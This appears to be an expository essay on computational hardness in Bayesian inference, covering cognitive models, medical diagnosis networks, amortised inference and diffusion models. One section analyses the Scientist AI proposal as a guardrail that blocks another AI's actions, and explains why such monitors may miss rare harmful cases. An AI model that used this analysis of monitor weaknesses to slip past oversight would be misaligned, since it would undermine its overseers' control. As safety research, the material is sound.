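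Icard accepts that finding the best program "can be difficult in general". Van Rooij and colleagues likewise note that deriving an optimal function may be intractable or even uncomputable, but they treat this as a separate problem from using the function afterwards. The distinction helps the modellers, since evolution and learning have far more time than a person making a decision. Even so, neither evolution nor learning can search through exponentially many possibilities. They may well find programs that are good enough, but a modeller who says this no longer claims that people make the best possible use of their resources.

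### A worked example of tractable approximation

Kwisthout and van Rooij illustrated their four requirements for claims of tractable approximation with Most Simple Explanation, a task Kwisthout had defined in 2010. As in MAP, some variables are neither observed nor to be explained. For each way of assigning values to those variables, some explanation is the most probable. The task is to find the explanation that is most probable under the largest number of these assignments.

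The notion of approximation they chose was expectation-approximation, an answer that is very likely to be the correct one. The algorithm picks worlds at random, works out the best explanation in each and takes a majority vote. If there are only two possible explanations, and the correct one wins in a share p of the worlds, then a standard bound on the error of majority votes guarantees an error of at most d when the number of samples N satisfies

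N ≥ ln(1/d) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

For an error of 5%, this gives 10 samples at p = 0.9 and about 15,000 at p = 0.51. The bound is higher than necessary (three samples are enough at 0.9, and roughly 6,800 at 0.51), but the number needed does rise steeply as p approaches 1/2. With twenty two-valued variables to fill in, there are about a million worlds, and p may exceed 1/2 by as little as 2^(−20). The formula then gives more than a trillion samples, so checking every world would be quicker.

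Kwisthout and van Rooij therefore restricted the inputs. They assumed that two randomly chosen worlds rarely have different winners, which keeps p well above one half. They also assumed low treewidth and few values per variable, because the algorithm must find the best explanation exactly in each sampled world. The vote is tractable under these restrictions, but computing the answer exactly is still intractable, so both approximation and restricted inputs are needed here.

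The method works partly because it draws worlds with equal probability, which is easy, instead of sampling from the posterior. Improbable worlds therefore count as much as probable ones. Suppose three unknown yes-or-no facts about a patient define eight worlds. Flu is the best diagnosis in seven of them, but the eighth has a posterior probability of 90% and strongly favours pneumonia. The most simple explanation is flu, although pneumonia is far more probable overall. A psychologist who adopts this model proposes a different account of what people compute, and would need evidence that people reason this way.

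The evidence for the restrictions is thin. Kwisthout and van Rooij suggest by analogy that human belief networks may have low treewidth, because programs that learn networks from data generalise better when they keep treewidth low, and people also seem to avoid fitting their beliefs too closely to the data. Kwisthout and van Rooij knew of no experiments showing that worlds rarely disagree in human belief networks. They cite theoretical work in support, including an early version of *One and Done?*, but the published calculation treats all values of p between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely, so it gives no reason to think that p is usually high.

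### Rescorla and predictive processing

Philosophers and neuroscientists still appeal to approximation in the way the letter criticised. Rescorla (2024) cites the letter to support the point that computing a posterior exactly may take more time and memory than a realistic agent has. He then says that we can "often tractably approximate the normative ideal", and that sampling algorithms approach the posterior fairly quickly in a wide range of cases. This is a reasonable description of statistical practice, and "often" makes it compatible with every hardness theorem. But it does not address the letter's main point, and a modeller still has to show that the inferences people make are among those cases.

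The same gap appears in predictive processing, the theory that the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and uses the errors to revise its hypotheses. The philosopher Andy Clark wrote in 2013 that a major virtue of this scheme is making the Bayesian brain computationally tractable. But suppose one level contains the logic network with the 2^(−2n) prior, with X0 as its only hypothesis and V as the only variable it predicts. Comparing a prediction with an observation is easy, but revising the probability of X0 after observing V is NP-hard, even approximately.

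Predicting V from X0 exactly is also NP-hard, although forward sampling can approximate it. Finding the hypotheses that minimise prediction error is NP-hard even when the error is tiny to begin with, so small errors do not make the theory tractable. Many predictive-processing models run fast because they assume bell-shaped distributions or independent variables. These assumptions exclude much of the structured knowledge that Bayesian models of reasoning and language rely on.

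Exact inference at each level becomes tractable if the network has low treewidth, its variables take few values, and there are few hypotheses and predictions. Neuroscientists do not yet know how to test for these properties in a brain. In one proposed design for running Bayesian networks on spiking neurons, the number of neurons grows exponentially with treewidth, but the design relies on biologically implausible assumptions.

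## Probabilistic AI systems: what the argument means for claims that they scale

The 2011 letter is about models of human cognition and does not discuss what AI systems can do. Its theorems are still relevant to AI because NP-hardness limits every algorithm, including any that a machine learns or discovers. Engineers building medical diagnosis programs ran into these limits long before the letter appeared, and they had their own reply.

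### A diagnostic network too large for exact inference

The Quick Medical Reference network, or QMR-DT, links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings such as symptoms and test results. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011, first published in a journal in 1999), Jaakkola and Jordan tested it on 48 difficult cases. Most findings have many possible causes, so a general exact algorithm would have needed tables over groups of about 150 variables. An exact algorithm designed for QMR-DT took time that grew exponentially with the number of findings present. It could handle roughly 20, but the median case had 36. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that this algorithm would take 50 years per case on average.

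In QMR-DT, the probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease, which makes absent findings easy to handle. The probability that a finding is present is one minus such a product, and multiplying many of these terms together produces exponentially many pieces. Jaakkola and Jordan replaced most of the terms with simpler expressions that split into one factor per disease. Each expression is an upper bound on the true value (or, in another version, a lower bound) for any value of an adjustable number, which the program chooses to make the bound as tight as possible. Variational methods like this one replace an enormous sum with an optimisation.

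The variational program took 0.29 seconds per case. In the four cases small enough to check against exact answers, a reader had to go through only the top 23 diseases on the program's list to find the 20 most probable. For a set of 24 cases, most of which exact methods could not handle, Jaakkola and Jordan used long sampling runs in place of exact answers. There the reader needed the top 30, compared with the top 70 for a sampler that ran thirty times as long as the program.

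Jaakkola and Jordan warned against concluding from the hardness theorems that exact and approximate inference are "equally hard". Their results support this warning and are evidence against the letter's claim that a fast program performs well only on inputs for which the computation was already tractable. No known exact method could handle most of their cases, yet the approximation seemed to work. Kwisthout and colleagues could answer that some unstated property of the cases made them easy to approximate. Jaakkola and Jordan identified a possible one, that sums over many diseases tend to average out, but they did not prove that this guarantees accuracy. When they computed guaranteed upper and lower limits for each disease's probability, about a third were tight and nearly half were too wide to be useful, partly because of rounding errors.

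### Moving the cost into training

The variational program starts afresh with every patient. With amortised inference, most of the computation happens once, during training. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, illustrate the method with a biologist who has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. The biologist assumes that average lengths vary between species around 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Training then goes as follows:

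1. The computer draws an average length for an imaginary species from the prior.
2. It draws several individual lengths for that species and hides the last one.
3. The network reads the other lengths and outputs a probability distribution for the hidden one.
4. The computer adjusts the network's weights so that the hidden length would have received a higher probability, and starts again with a new species.

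No step applies Bayes' rule, but the predictions that score best on average over all the imaginary species are the Bayesian ones, so training pushes the network towards them. For the three measured insects, the Bayesian prediction is about 13.8 cm with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. A trained network can approximate this in a single pass, without further training. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that training finds the best weights, but they report that it often comes close in practice.

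*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious system based on this principle. The system, called Scientist AI, would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data, sampling each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The prior favours short theories. A neural network called the inference machine would train on data simulated from those theories and learn to estimate the probability of any statement given any other.

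The safety case depends on averaging over theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that a certain action would be harmful. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, so it may produce a system that confidently predicts the action is safe. Averaging over both theories gives the action an even chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues would use such estimates as a guardrail, blocking another AI system's action whenever the estimated probability of harm exceeds a set threshold.

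Bengio and colleagues accept that exact inference is intractable. They compare it to Go, whose rules fit on a page but whose perfect play is infeasible to compute. Neural networks trained on simulated games still became better at Go than any human. Bengio and colleagues offer a guarantee that Scientist AI's answers should converge on the correct probability as computing power grows, because that probability is the single best solution to its training objective. Like the guarantee that Sanborn and colleagues cited for samplers, this one sets no limit on how much computation is needed. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers have tried these methods only on theories in narrow domains, short enough for small networks to generate, and that it "remains to be shown" how they scale.

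### What the theorems rule out

The logic network from the earlier proofs, with one change, can test whether a sufficiently long training run would get around the hardness theorems. We can build one network for all formulas of a given size, rather than a new network for each formula, by including a switch for every possible clause and using the evidence to set which clauses are on. With the 2^(−2n) prior, the probability that X0 is true is again either 0 or almost 1, depending on whether the chosen formula has a solution. A trained system that answered every query about this network with an error below 0.4 would therefore decide every 3-SAT formula of that size.

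If training and answering both took polynomial time, randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP. Unlimited training would probably not help either, because the finished system would have to encode correct answers for all those formulas in a polynomial number of weights, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

The theorems rule out a small error on every query from every network, but not necessarily on the queries that actually arise, which is all most applications need. A guardrail may need more, because the situations in which a catastrophic action looks safe could be very rare.

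Average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on rare queries. A common training score is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 to a harm that is certain to occur, its loss on that query is 6.9. If such queries make up one in a million training examples, the mistake adds about 0.000007 to the average loss, which is too little for anyone to notice in the training results.

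Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, proved that the gap between average and guaranteed performance depends on computational complexity as well as training. Liu considers someone who knows the exact randomised program that generates a signal and must choose an action after seeing the signal. Suppose a patient has one of two equally probable diseases, and the right treatment is worth 10 and the wrong one 6. A doctor who gives the same treatment whatever the test result gets at least 60% of the best possible payoff. If P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 60% after every result of every such test, even when each test has only two possible results.

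Good average performance is easier to achieve when a test has few possible results. The doctor's computer can simulate the test many times for each disease and count how often each result occurs. By Liu's formula, with 100 possible results, about 47,000 simulations per disease are enough to reach 95% of the best average payoff with 99% confidence. This works because a result that almost never occurs barely affects the average. In Liu's proof for the guaranteed case, the difficult result can be so rare that no feasible number of simulations would produce it. If a test can have exponentially many results, even good average performance becomes hard to achieve. In the example, the doctor can get 80% of the best average payoff by ignoring the test, and no efficient method can then guarantee more.

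### How Bengio and colleagues would handle rare queries

Part of their answer is to choose the training examples. The world model can generate as much data as the developers' resources allow, so they can simulate dangerous situations that are rare in reality. This should help with any danger they can describe or that the world model already represents.

A more serious failure is for the world model to miss a good theory altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare training to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where an explorer who hasn't visited every spot can't be sure of having found every peak. If the missing theory is the one that predicts harm, the estimated probability of harm could be close to zero. They would give the system all existing human scientific theories to evaluate, so that it at least doesn't overlook ideas people have already had. They acknowledge that this doesn't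 guarantee it will discover better theories.

The training method also favours theories that require less computation. Bengio and colleagues point out that when inference under a theory requires a lot of computation, the inference machine will tend to underestimate how well that theory fits the data. They regard this as useful, since it explains why a chemist works with chemical theories instead of solving the equations of quantum physics. But a true theory can then lose probability for reasons unrelated to the evidence, which matters if that theory predicts harm.

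For smaller errors, they propose putting a confidence interval around each probability and making the threshold stricter when the interval is wide. If the limit is 1% and the network estimates a 0.2% chance of harm with an interval that reaches 3%, a cautious guardrail would block the action. The network could also reason longer about difficult queries before it answers.

Confidence intervals are a sensible precaution, but they face the same problem. In the logic network with clause switches, the true probability is always close to 0 or 1, so a valid interval narrower than 0.9 would reveal whether the formula has a solution. An efficient method must therefore give some queries an interval that is either wrong or nearly useless. Intervals based on past errors are usually valid on average over similar queries, which again leaves rare queries without a guarantee. Strictly guaranteed intervals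 are safer, but the QMR-DT results suggest that a guardrail that blocked every action with a useless interval could block a great many harmless actions.

### When the model is learned

For some learned models, inference is hard on ordinary queries too. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, 2024) proved this for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Such a model can serve as a prior over plausible images. The goal is then to sample from the images that could have produced a given blurred photograph or incomplete MRI scan.

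Gupta and colleagues' proof uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert for most outputs. Suppose every data point consists of a random string s followed by f(s). Generating data points is easy, because one can pick s and compute f(s). But filling in the first half from the second half alone means inverting f. In their full construction, they hide f(s) in the fine detail of the numbers, so that noise soon erases it. This lets them prove that a neural network of moderate size can represent the distribution well enough for a diffusion model to sample from it quickly.

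If one-way functions exist, sampling from the posterior of this model takes more than polynomial time, even for an algorithm that may fail on a tenth of the measurements. Amortising the computation through training does not avoid the problem, since a polynomial-time training run followed by fast answers would itself invert f efficiently. Joan Bruna and Jiequn Han showed separately in 2024 that posterior sampling can be hard even when the prior is as simple as a series of fair coin flips, a result summarised in *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025).

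It is unclear how much this matters for real images. Xun, Gupta and Price, who all worked on the 2024 proof, call its distribution "adversarial, bizarre" in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025). They showed that posterior sampling takes only polynomial time if the network's errors are small enough and the prior is log-concave, which is true of bell curves but not of distributions with several separate peaks. If a rough reconstruction is available, the prior needs to be log-concave only near the true image. Even a simplified version of the 2024 example becomes easy with such a reconstruction, because a close enough estimate of the data point reveals s. Xun and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may lie only in finding the right region. This is the kind of work the letter called for, with a stated restriction and a proof, but they have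 not shown that real images satisfy the restriction.

Nearly all of these results still hold after the refutation of ETH. Liu's theorem about exact choice assumes that P ≠ PP, a class of problems about whether most possible assignments satisfy a formula. The theorem about guarantees after every signal assumes that P ≠ NP. The theorems about average payoffs assume that BPP does not contain every problem in SZK, a class whose presumed hardness underlies several cryptographic systems. The new 3-SAT algorithms can also count solutions, which is close to what PP requires, but they take far more than polynomial time.

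The main theorem of Gupta and colleagues requires only that one-way functions exist, so the refutation does not affect it. They also proved that posterior sampling takes time exponential in the number of measurements if some one-way function takes exponential time to invert. The refutation eliminates some candidates for that function. Gupta and colleagues mention candidates that constant-depth circuits can compute, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Inverting such a function amounts to satisfying a formula whose clauses contain at most k variables, for some fixed k. OpenAI's algorithm does this in less than exponential time for every fixed k, according to Computational Complexity. More complicated functions could still support the exponential bound.

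### Complexity theory as an argument against AI claims

Some researchers use complexity theory to argue against broader claims about AI. In *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (2026), van Rooij offers definitions from her earlier work as a defence against exaggerated claims. Among them is the requirement that an algorithm turn every input into the required output, with no human filling in missing steps. By that standard, a system that succeeds on many inputs has not necessarily solved the general problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and colleagues made the stronger claim that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. Their theorem concerns the task of finding, from samples of human behaviour, a program of limited size that reproduces such behaviour better than chance. This result about learning does not follow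 from the letter, which concerns inference in a given model. Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours, and that it ignores the built-in biases of particular learning systems. The letter's advice to look for tractable restrictions supports his objection, since the distribution of human behaviour is surely not arbitrary.

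Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, concluded from similar hardness results that perfect moral machines are impossible. That conclusion is much safer because it applies only to perfect machines and does not limit how good an imperfect one could be.

The discovery of the 3-SAT algorithm shows that inferring a limit on AI from worst-case hardness alone is unreliable. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm after producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text), and the proof checker Lean has verified the result. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-hard, and someone who reasoned from that fact alone would have expected AI systems to fail at difficult open problems. This success is consistent with the theorem, since nobody supposes that the model could find every short proof.

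A computer can check a finished mathematical proof, so an AI system can fail many times as long as one attempt succeeds. A safety guardrail lacks this advantage, because a posterior probability usually comes with no such check. In the logic network, confirming that the probability of X0 is close to 0 means confirming that a formula has no solution, and nobody knows a method that gives a short proof of this for every such formula.
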